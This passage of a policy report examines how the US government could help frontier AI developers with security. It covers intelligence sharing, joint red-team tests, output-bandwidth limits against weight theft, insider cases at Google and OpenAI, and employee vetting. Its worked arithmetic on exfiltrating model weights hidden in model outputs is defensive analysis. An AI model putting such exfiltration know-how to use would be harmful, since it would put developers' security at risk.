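| 2 | An analyst translates the message and writes a top-secret report | The same, but with the company described only as "a US company" |
| 5 | An official who deals with AI developers reads the report and asks which company it is | No change |
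| 6 | The NSA gives the official the name | The full details, for cleared readers only |
| 9 | The NSA approves an unclassified version | "State hackers are using false job offers against AI companies", and the server address |
| 10 | The official sends this version to three AI companies | The same |
| 11 | An engineer at the targeted company searches its records | The engineer finds that one laptop contacted the server on day 8 |

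The engineer disconnects the laptop, cancels its owner's passwords and checks what else the laptop could reach. The company reports this to the official, and the other two companies report that they found nothing. The NSA then knows which company the hackers have reached and can give it more detail. Mitch and colleagues propose nearly the same process, in which a single intermediary agency collects and anonymises the answers.

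The warning reached the company two days after the attack, without most of the details that would have made it useful. The NSA removed the engineers' names and the date because those details appeared in only one message, so publishing them would have shown the foreign unit that someone was reading its messages. It could release the server address because a commercial security firm might have found that without an intercept. The agencies' task is often harder than in this example, where the original message was clear. Real intelligence is often fragmentary, and a warning based on it is vague because nobody has more information.

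### Clearances and declassification

If the company had employed a security manager with the right clearance, officials could have shown her the full report on day 6, two days before the attack. She would have had to read it in a secure room without her phone, and she could not have told the four engineers why she was interested in them. But she could have had their laptops checked on a routine pretext and warned all staff about false recruiters. Mitch and colleagues note that clearances allow deeper cooperation but limit who inside the company can hear about it. Google already handles classified information, while newer developers may lack both secure rooms and cleared staff. Anthropic has asked the government to speed up clearances for the industry.

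Agencies could instead declassify more, and sooner. The analyst could write the unclassified version at the same time as the secret one, under a standing rule that lets agencies release server addresses within a day. The company would then have had the address on day 3 and could have blocked it before the attack. But the foreign unit might notice three companies blocking a server it had not yet used, guess the reason, and change how it communicates. The NSA would then lose a source that could have revealed the next ten attacks.

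The better remedy depends on the decision the company has to make. An engineer who has to stop an attack this week needs only the address, but needs it quickly. An executive deciding whether to spend $300 million on better security needs the background as well, and can usually wait another week to hear it in a secure room.

### What developers told RAND

Mitch and colleagues interviewed people in government, the AI industry and cybersecurity for RAND's 2025 study of how to secure frontier AI. Interviewees complained that the government's information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were offering it. One person in the industry said officials shared too much tactical detail, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend.

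These complaints are plausible but rest on thin evidence. The footnotes cite one industry interview from March 2025 and a congressional report from 2015. A 2019 survey of security staff in many industries is consistent with them, since no more than 18% named a government programme as their main source of threat information. Developers have also made some of these complaints publicly. In 2025, Anthropic asked for both classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies.

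RAND's first recommendation is that developers tell the government what intelligence they need before anyone builds a new system for sharing it. RAND notes that companies have ignored several earlier federal platforms, and that a security team with too many alerts may miss the important one. It also recommends that a single agency deal with AI developers, and suggests that CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence work better than CAISI.

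### Joint test attacks

Many developers already use outside testers or their own staff to attack their networks. Some federal red teams plan their attacks from classified reports, so a government team can add knowledge of how foreign states break in. Government teams can also take longer, as a patient spy might well do. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests usually last two or three months, while CISA once spent about eight months testing a single federal agency.

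Before a government team tests a company's security by attacking its systems, the company has to agree in writing which systems the team may attack and name someone who can halt the test if it starts to disrupt real work. Afterwards, the company gets a list of weaknesses in order of urgency, with advice on repairing them. The NSA and CISA already do such tests free for some defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and RAND suggests extending the service to frontier developers.

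Companies may hesitate because the attackers might see trade secrets or customers' data, and a bad result might bring regulators. RAND suggests starting with a purple-team exercise, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders and explain each move as they go. Defenders learn faster this way, and the company knows what the attackers did on its systems. The exercise is less realistic, though, since it cannot show whether the defenders would have noticed a real intruder.

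Agencies also have few teams that can run these tests. If each test took eight months, testing six developers once a year would occupy four teams full-time. Military red teams already have more requests than they can easily meet and struggle to keep staff, and CISA lost some of its testers in 2025.

### Shared research

NSPM-11 offers joint research on security that companies "cannot undertake alone". This may be the most valuable help, because some of the equipment for RAND's top security level did not exist when RAND described that level. Two of the three projects that Mitch and colleagues suggest are a tamper-resistant device large enough to hold a frontier model's weights and confidential computing, in which a chip protects the weights even while using them. New AI chips can do this, but nobody had shown that it works across the huge clusters that train and run frontier models.

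The third project is a limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which works because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model. Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, customers receive 6 gigabytes of text a day, and a hardware limit cuts the connection at 10. A thief who hides the weights among the answers can take at most 4 gigabytes a day:

2,000 ÷ 4 = 500 days

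By then the model would be well out of date. If the thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the theft would take 125 days, which would still give the company a good chance of noticing. The limit would be much less useful for a service that produces video, because its normal traffic would be large enough to hide a theft.

Any of these projects would require the developer to lend engineers and computing time and to let researchers test unfinished equipment on a realistic system. The chips used for this work could otherwise be training the next model. The government could pay for prototypes and let its own classified computing centres buy the first units. Everyone would benefit from a working design, including competitors who contributed nothing, which helps to explain why no company has paid for all of this itself.

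### Data centres

NSPM-11 mentions the physical and cyber security of data centres but does not specify what agencies would do to support it. A government team could check the fences and guards, the systems that control power and cooling, and the companies that supply equipment. The team might also know that a foreign intelligence service has approached one of those suppliers, which an inspection of the building would not reveal. The Energy Department is a sensible partner for this work because its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

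The company would have to hand over floor plans, lists of suppliers and details of its backup power. This information would help someone plan sabotage, so it needs careful protection. Many developers rent their computers from a cloud provider, sometimes in a building that belongs to a third company. In that case, the building's owner has to agree as well as the developer.

### The services defence contractors already get

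The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 within its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which helps defence contractors for free. Contractors can have the NSA check every web address their computers look up and block those that hackers are known to use. The NSA can also scan their internet-facing systems for unpatched flaws and share threat intelligence with them. The Pentagon runs a separate programme that analyses malicious software and helps contractors investigate break-ins.

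A company normally needs a Pentagon contract or access to the Pentagon's non-public information to use these services. It gives the NSA a list of its systems, and the address-checking service necessarily reveals which sites the company's computers try to reach. Some AI developers already qualify through their defence work, and NSPM-11 seems to allow similar help for those that do not.

These tools help a small aircraft parts manufacturer with no security staff a lot, but they help a frontier developer less because it can afford good commercial versions of most of them. The main attraction for the developer is probably a relationship with NSA analysts it can call during an attack.

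### CISA's work with AI companies

CISA works with AI companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. A company can report an attack or a flaw to CISA, which analyses the report, removes the company's name and sends the useful part to others. The collaborative has rehearsed attacks on AI systems with developers and published a guide to sharing information in January 2025. Because its information is unclassified, the collaborative can share it faster than the NSA can share its own, but it cannot draw as freely on secret sources. The legal protection a company gets when it shares such data falls under commercial secrecy.

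The administration also wants an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Banking, power and other industries already have ISACs, in which competitors warn one another about attacks. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that a draft memo was circulating among agencies but that there was no timeline. He said the government wanted to get the design right so that companies would not set up a rival group. AI companies may feel little urgency because the Frontier Model Forum already does part of an ISAC's job.

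CISA has been a weakened partner. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, about a quarter of the staff, although the agency's acting director planned to hire more than 300 people. The agency had not replaced its chief AI officer and did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos when other agencies did. Someone in the industry told Axios that the cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Some experts doubt that CISA was very effective even before the cuts, but companies still need someone to contact when they have a warning to share.

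### Britain's arrangement

British support is easier to find because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) publish joint security advice for young technology companies, so a founder doesn't need to know which agency deals with which threat. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and the NPSA is part of the security service MI5.

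An organisation can register its internet addresses with the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts it when those addresses appear in reports of malicious activity, including some reports that are not available commercially. Under a scheme called Industry 100, companies lend staff to the NCSC, usually part-time, and continue to pay them. Someone who spends a day a week at the NCSC learns what its analysts worry about and can tell them what a company could use. Such secondments would be a cheap way to deal with the complaints that RAND heard. In 2024 the government also announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together the intelligence agencies, the AI Security Institute and universities.

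However, Britain has less to protect. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent is American, and most frontier developers keep their staff and computers in the United States. The NCSC can warn an American company about a Russian hacking group, but it cannot inspect a data centre in Texas. Much of its help is general advice, which suits a start-up better than a company facing a determined foreign state.

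### Too many agencies

An American developer could hear from the NSA about foreign hackers, from CISA about software flaws, from the FBI about a suspicious login, from the Treasury about Gold Eagle and from the Commerce Department's testers about its next model. Each request may be reasonable, but the same few security engineers have to answer them all. Two agencies might also give conflicting advice, or each assume the other has passed on a warning.

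NSPM-11 tells agencies to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable". Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a May report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over which of them should evaluate models. Government Technology reported that the Biden administration set up a task force, chaired by the AI Safety Institute and including the NSA and CISA, to plan joint risk assessments and test attacks. The new Super Intelligence Force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that it does not include CISA. Without the main civilian cyber agency, the force will probably not end the confusion among agencies.

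### Help that companies can refuse

Partnerships with "willing" companies protect only the companies that agree. A careless developer may decline because it doesn't want anyone to see its network, and one that accepts a test can still ignore the results. Section 4(c) gives the agencies no power to make a developer accept a test or act on the results.

Officials can make companies' consent harder to get. In August Joseph Alm, a senior Department of Homeland Security official, said that frequent conversations with AI executives would do more than regulation to prevent security crises. He also said that the government had many tools for stopping a company that went too far, but declined to name them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Given both statements, an executive might reasonably want a lawyer present at such conversations.

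Voluntary help could also become an expected part of doing business. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) raises this worry about another part of NSPM-11, a reserve of private AI experts whom the government could call on. The same could happen to security partnerships if Pentagon buyers came to prefer companies that had joined one. Some reluctant developers would then join, but they probably wouldn't be the most candid participants.

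### Would the NSA keep a flaw for itself?

The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and the same software flaw can matter to both jobs. Its director, Joshua Rudd, also commands the military's hackers at US Cyber Command. Before his confirmation, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) that he would keep "a strategic balance between the distinct roles". DiMolfetta writes that the NSA has reportedly tested Mythos on the defences of American military networks and on finding weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

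Suppose an NSA team testing an American AI company finds a previously unknown flaw in the software that manages the company's computing cluster, and Chinese developers use the same software. If the NSA tells the software's maker, the maker will fix the flaw for every user, including the Chinese developers. If the NSA says nothing, it may gain a way into Chinese companies, but the American company stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

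The government replies that the NSA does not decide alone whether to tell a maker about a flaw. Under rules the White House published in 2017, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a board drawn from several departments, including Commerce and Homeland Security, makes that decision. The rules favour disclosure unless there is a strong reason for secrecy. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. The December warnings about encryption fit this account, since the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director all spoke publicly. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes Philip Reiner, head of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, as saying the government "moved fast".

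But the December case is weak evidence, because the companies made the discoveries and could have published them whatever the NSA wanted. The 91% figure doesn't show how serious the other 9% were. One flaw the NSA kept was in Microsoft Windows, and the agency reportedly used it for more than five years. Somebody stole the NSA's tool for exploiting it and put it online in 2017, and within weeks North Korean hackers had used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

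The 2017 rules also leave out most of what a test at an AI company would find. They cover flaws in products, but not mistakes in how an organisation has set up its own systems, such as a storage server that gives too many people access. The NSA has little to gain from hiding such a mistake from the company, but any guarantee that the agency will report it to the company would have to come from their agreement.

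A developer could reduce both risks by insisting before the test that the team promise to report every flaw to it within a few days, including flaws in other companies' products. This promise would be easier to check in a purple-team exercise, because the developer's own defenders would be watching when the team found a flaw.

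## Counterintelligence support: insiders, vetting and foreign staff

Government hackers who test a developer's network can show how an outsider might get in, but they are much less help against an engineer who already has legitimate access to the files. The company's own security team may notice that engineer copying files. Counterintelligence officers try to find out whether he is working for a foreign intelligence service, ideally before he copies anything.

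Intelligence agencies know which technologies foreign services want, what sort of employee they approach and how they pay their sources. In the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals*, for example, the FBI's director says two Chinese nationals accused of trying to recruit American service members paid their sources using dead drops (hidden places for leaving money). A company's security guard would see nothing unusual in a dead drop. The FBI, unlike a company, can also get warrants. For national-security surveillance inside the United States, it generally needs an order from a special court, which must find probable cause that the target is working for a foreign power. Officials can also search visa applications, border records and intelligence files for a name an employer would not recognize.

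### From a briefing to a search warrant

Counterintelligence support usually starts with a briefing, in which an FBI agent tells a developer's executives which foreign services are interested in the company and how they tend to recruit. The executives then decide what to pass on. They can warn all staff about flattering job offers or paid consulting for unfamiliar firms. Federal law bars employers from discriminating by national origin, so executives cannot lawfully respond to a briefing about China by refusing to hire people of Chinese origin.

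Employers screen applicants themselves before hiring. An employer may confirm an applicant's identity, degrees and past jobs. With the applicant's written consent, it can also buy a background report, but it must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. It generally cannot require citizenship unless a law, an executive order or a government contract does, and federal law bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests. Unless the job needs a clearance, the government has little part in this stage beyond any checks it made when issuing a visa.

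Continuing checks matter more than checks before hiring, since a foreign intelligence service may approach an employee years after they join. A company can log which files staff open and which rooms they enter, and it can ask them to declare outside jobs. Some states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. In California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, a company normally cannot ask for the password to an employee's personal social media account.

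If a company suspects an employee, it decides whether and when to call the FBI. Contractors that hold classified information must report suspicious contacts, but no general federal law requires other companies to do so. Many managers would naturally rather talk to the employee first, but that can give the person time to delete files or leave the country.

When the company investigates an employee, it may examine its own laptops, logs and camera footage, interview him, suspend or dismiss him, and sue to recover its secrets. It may not search his home, tap his phone or get into his private email, which FBI agents can do with a court's permission. The company also has to be careful about acting on the agents' instructions, because a court may then treat its search as a government search that needed a warrant.

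### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. According to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's custom chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The secrets the department lists do not include model weights.

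While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about his ties to either company.

ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* gives the prosecution's account of how Ding avoided notice and how Google caught him. He pasted material into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. In December 2023, after an alert about some of the uploads, a Google investigator confronted him. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented his company at an investor conference. After the FBI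 was told, it got warrants for his house and his cloud account.

So Google, one of the richest and most experienced companies in the industry, took more than a year and a half to confront Ding. Better ongoing vetting might have connected the uploads with his trips to China. Government records might also have helped, since in late 2023 he applied to a Shanghai talent programme, a state scheme that encourages skilled people to move to China. But the main run of uploads had ended months earlier.

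A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. Both sets of counts concerned the same files. For theft, prosecutors had to show that Ding took trade secrets for the benefit of someone other than Google, knowing this would injure Google. For economic espionage, they also had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one.

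Prosecutors did not have to show that Beijing had sent Ding. Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. The prosecution failed because the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit when he was copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Much of the most striking evidence of a link to the state, including the talent-programme application, dates from later in 2023.

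Such charges can succeed. In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a former General Electric engineer's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. But prosecutors need evidence of the defendant's state of mind, which company logs rarely contain.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to about a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. He called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort". In his August ruling he had called them "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but neither sounds much like the work of a professional spy.

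The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage verdicts reinstated, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his own conviction. For now, Ding stands convicted of commercial theft but not of spying for China. The Justice Department's announcement of the January verdict is therefore out of date, because it quotes an FBI official saying Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government".

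On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the department said had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, and China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The government can impose such sanctions without persuading a jury, so they add little to the evidence against Ding or anyone else.

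### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old OpenAI engineer, over the hidden recorder. No court has found that he did anything wrong. The interception charge carries up to five years in prison and does not require a link to a foreign state.

*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the complaint, which says that Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 and had no authority to enter the conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed the recorder around 28 September and found that its contents were encrypted. In the same week, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask how to build a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypt a memory card. The person also allegedly asked about the device OpenAI later found, giving its unique hardware address.

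Prosecutors opposed bail, saying Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project and told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they also said he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and that a Saudi military official had paid for the tickets on which his wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing *Fortune*, adds that investigators reported access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and searches in an OpenAI tool for meetings with Saudi officials and Humain, the state's AI company.

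The defence has an innocent explanation for some of this. Alfozan has lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview due on 6 November, which is some evidence against a plan to flee. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that his lawyer denies any foreign plot. A Saudi engineer at a famous AI company would get job offers from home even if he weren't a spy. None of that would explain the recorder, if it was his. Prosecutors themselves wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both.

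The judge ordered Alfozan held on 19 October but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The defence motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC. The release does not clear him, because a bail hearing mainly decides whether a defendant will return to court and whether he is dangerous. But prosecutors had still not charged him with spying after weeks of searching.

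Saudi Arabia has been accused of recruiting technology staff before. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes allegations that Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah got private information about Twitter users and passed it to Saudi officials. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and Alzabarah left the country before prosecutors could charge him. The case is good evidence that a state will recruit people who already work at a technology company, though it is not evidence about Alfozan.

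### Vetting options

An ordinary background check would probably not have stopped either Ding or Alfozan. Ding had worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google, and began copying files three years after he joined. Alfozan had a degree from MIT and internships at well-known companies. No criminal record or false qualification appears in published accounts of either man.

More thorough vetting is possible, but the more useful kinds need the government.

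| Option | Who does it | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference checks | Employer | Invented jobs and false degrees | A spy can have a real career |
| Commercial background report | Screening company, with the applicant's consent | Convictions, lawsuits, sometimes debts | Poor coverage of foreign records |
| Enhanced private check | Specialist investigators | Foreign businesses, patents, ties to military universities | Investigators may use nationality as a shortcut |
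| Government name check | Agency with legal authority to do it | Links to people the agency already suspects | The employer may never learn the reason for a refusal |
| Security clearance | Government, for a sponsored employee | Foreign contacts, finances and personal history | Slow, and normally open only to citizens |

A developer can get clearances for its researchers only if a government agency sponsors the company and there is classified work to do. Each applicant fills in a long form about relatives, travel, money and foreign contacts, and investigators may interview former colleagues and neighbours. After that, automated checks continue to screen for arrests, debts and other warning signs. A non-citizen with a rare skill can occasionally get a limited authorisation, but this would not work for a large share of a research team.

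Clearances also fail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, passed two lie-detector tests during that time.

The name check is less familiar and may suit AI companies better. American nuclear plants already send workers' fingerprints to the FBI before giving them unescorted access to sensitive areas. High-risk chemical plants sent workers' details to the Department of Homeland Security, which checked them against the terrorist watchlist, until Congress let the programme lapse in 2023. An AI version would have to use counterintelligence files, which contain far more rumour than a list of criminal convictions. The government would need clear legal authority to use these files to decide who gets a private job, and a way for people to correct mistakes.

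Britain vets some foreign researchers before they arrive through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Students and researchers from many countries need a Foreign Office certificate to work on sensitive subjects at universities and some other research employers. Citizens of the United States, the European Union and several other allies are exempt. The scheme means most universities don't have to guess who is a risk, but it relies heavily on nationality and cannot detect someone whom a foreign intelligence service recruits after the certificate arrives.

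### When showing someone a file counts as an export

If a company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in the United States, American export rules treat this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as such a "deemed export".

If sending a chip design to China would require an export licence, an employer also needs a licence before it lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa read the design. It does not need one for a Chinese engineer with a green card, because the rule exempts permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. It can share published papers with either engineer without a licence. Employers have to consider this early, because when they sponsor a skilled worker's visa, they must certify on the form whether the job requires an export licence.

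How much this affects AI developers depends on what the Commerce Department decides to control. In January 2025 it issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, but that May it said it would not enforce it. Its action against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that it can still restrict foreign access to a model at short notice. If it put similar controls on training methods, some researchers might need licences to continue their own projects.

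The rule on foreign staff would be a poor defence against insiders. It would have exempted Ding, who became a permanent resident in 2021, before the thefts began, and Alfozan, who got his green card in 2020. Foreign services also recruit American citizens, whom the rule doesn't cover.

Companies that apply export rules too broadly can break discrimination law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens, partly by making permanent residents show a foreign passport. An export rule may require a company to keep a particular person from seeing a particular file, but it does not generally allow the company to stop hiring foreigners to avoid paperwork.

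### The case for government help with vetting

The best reason for government-assisted vetting is that a company can do everything else properly and still hire a spy, because officials may be the only ones who know that a recruiter works for an intelligence service or that an applicant has met him. NSPM-11 includes vetting among the help agencies can offer, presumably for this reason.

A common system would also remove a disadvantage that careful companies face. If one developer makes researchers wait three months for a check and its rivals make offers within a week, the first will lose good people and soon drop the check. Small companies would benefit most, since they are the least able to investigate a candidate's career in another country.

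Government vetting could reduce discrimination. An employer that cannot tell which Chinese applicants have worrying connections may quietly avoid all of them. Individual checks by officials with better information would let most of those applicants show that the suspicion was unfounded. Vetting might also give staff someone to tell if a foreign intelligence service threatens their relatives, which is difficult to discuss with a manager who controls their promotion. This argument depends on officials judging people individually and quickly.

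### The talent that vetting could drive away

The American AI industry relies on foreign-born researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, estimated that 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. First degrees are an imperfect measure of citizenship, and some of those who studied in China have since become Americans. The National Foundation for American Policy, which favours more open immigration, found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies.

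Most Chinese AI researchers who come to the United States seem to want to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This suggests that the industry can keep most of them despite some suspicion. It also shows how much the country could lose if vetting made their working lives intolerable.

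A researcher who leaves can legally take home years of experience, which may be worth more than what a spy could copy. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The US government held him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its missiles. One case doesn't prove a rule, but this one suggests that excessive caution can also create a security risk.

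### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was meant to stop economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In late 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, and found that only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both offences. Many of the others concerned what academics had told universities and funding agencies about their Chinese connections. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, and nearly 90% of all defendants were of Chinese heritage.

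The conviction figure makes the campaign look somewhat worse than it was, since many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where US authorities couldn't arrest them. Prosecutors also had successes. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal American aviation secrets. But that same year a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, and in January 2022 the Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen of MIT.

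Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias, but he accepted that the campaign had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China more harshly. A survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States, published in 2023, suggests this perception was strong. In it, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving. Survey answers are weaker evidence than departures, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply, but the percentages are too high to dismiss.

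The failures were worst where prosecutors treated a connection to China, or a failure to declare one, as a substitute for evidence of theft. The people who vet staff could easily make the same mistake, and it would be less likely to be discovered, because someone who fails a secret check gets no trial.

### The Justice Department's new task force

In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a new task force in this field. The department had set up a similar body, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, with the Commerce Department in 2023. The strike force brings together prosecutors, federal agents and export-control officials to keep advanced technology from hostile states. Prosecutors coordinated the Ding case through the strike force.

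A task force can bring together experts on AI and on foreign intelligence services, and give a worried company one team to call. It cannot create a new crime or expand the FBI's surveillance powers, both of which require Congress to act. It also cannot make up for missing evidence of a defendant's intent, and the espionage charges against Ding failed for lack of such evidence.

The number of people charged would be a bad measure of how well counterintelligence support works. Prosecutors under pressure to produce cases may pursue the easiest ones, which under the China Initiative were often about paperwork. And if a company calls early enough to prevent a theft, there may be no prosecution.

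### Two spies among 2,000 staff

Even a good screening system will mostly flag innocent people if spies are rare. In this invented example, a developer has 2,000 staff, two of whom are spies. Its screen catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, it flags:

2 × 0.80 = 1.6 spies

1,998 × 0.05 ≈ 100 other people

About 102 people are flagged, and fewer than two of them are spies, so a flagged employee has roughly a 1 in 63 chance of being one. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 100 innocent people and still have a 36% chance of having missed at least one spy.

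The National Research Council reached a similar result for lie detectors in 2003. It imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and calculated that a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 innocent people.

The flag is still useful, because a flagged employee is about 16 times as likely to be a spy as one picked at random, for whom the chance is only 1 in 1,000. That is a good reason to investigate someone, but far too weak to justify dismissal. Suppose a reviewer then examines all 102 cases using different evidence, such as what each person copied, and correctly identifies 90% of the spies and clears 98% of the others. On average, about 1.4 spies and two innocent people would remain under suspicion. That would justify calling the FBI, but not telling colleagues that a spy has been caught.

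The second check helps this much only if it uses different evidence. If the screen flags an engineer because his parents live in Shanghai, and the reviewer is suspicious for the same reason, the company has counted one fact twice. The reviewer should also hear the employee's explanation, unless doing so would warn a real suspect, and should keep the flag out of the employee's personnel file if the review doesn't support it. Otherwise managers could use old flags to punish a whistleblower.

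Screening by birthplace does much worse. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 were born in China, including both spies, which is the best case for this method. The company would have to investigate 600 people to find two spies, or 1 in 300. If China had instead recruited someone from the other 1,400, the screening would miss them.

### Limiting access by role

A company can reduce the damage from unidentified spies by restricting access to the model weights and the most valuable research. Suppose only 60 of the 2,000 staff have access. If each spy had a 30% chance of getting one of those jobs, the average number of spies with access would fall from 2 to 0.6. It would fall to 0.06 if spies were no more likely than anyone else to have those jobs, but that is too optimistic because a spy will try to get one.

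The company could then concentrate its vetting on those 60 people. The same screen would wrongly flag about three of them, compared with 100 across the whole company, and about one in seven of the people flagged would be a spy. A small security team can also review three or four people thoroughly. The other 1,940 people at the company would need only ordinary employment checks, whatever their citizenship.

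Access limits hinder research, because researchers often solve problems by talking to people on other projects. They also protect weights better than they protect research methods, and neither they nor vetting would affect distillation.

The limits also have to work in practice. OpenAI had restricted the conference room where its staff found the recorder, and the complaint says that Alfozan was not allowed in. If the allegations are true, he went in anyway, and the recorder was there for about two days before anyone noticed it.

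## Four designs for a security regime

No American official routinely checks how well AI companies enforce their own security rules. In a 2025 study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to strengthen security at these companies. They range from a regulator that can halt a developer's training runs to a system in which companies govern themselves and the government offers voluntary help, much as the NSA does now.

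### How RAND studied other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules in other industries, interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity in early 2025, and read the academic, government and industry literature. They count seven sets of rules, but one of their lists has eight, which cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, unclassified defence data, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards.

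The interviews coincided with a change of president, which made some officials reluctant to talk, and few of the people interviewed worked at AI companies. A more serious limit is that organisations publish little about how secure they are, so the study could not establish which rules produced the best security. The available evidence mostly showed whether organisations followed the rules, which is easier to observe but does not necessarily mean they were secure.

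### Four things a regime needs

Mitch and colleagues found that these regimes worked less well if any of four elements was weak: the capacity of the body in charge, the security requirements, the checks on compliance, or enforcement.

American health-privacy regulation is an example of rules without enough capacity to enforce them. The rules cover more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the office that enforces them lost 30% of its investigators, while complaints and breaches rose. At one point it had 60 investigators, or one for more than 16,000 organisations.

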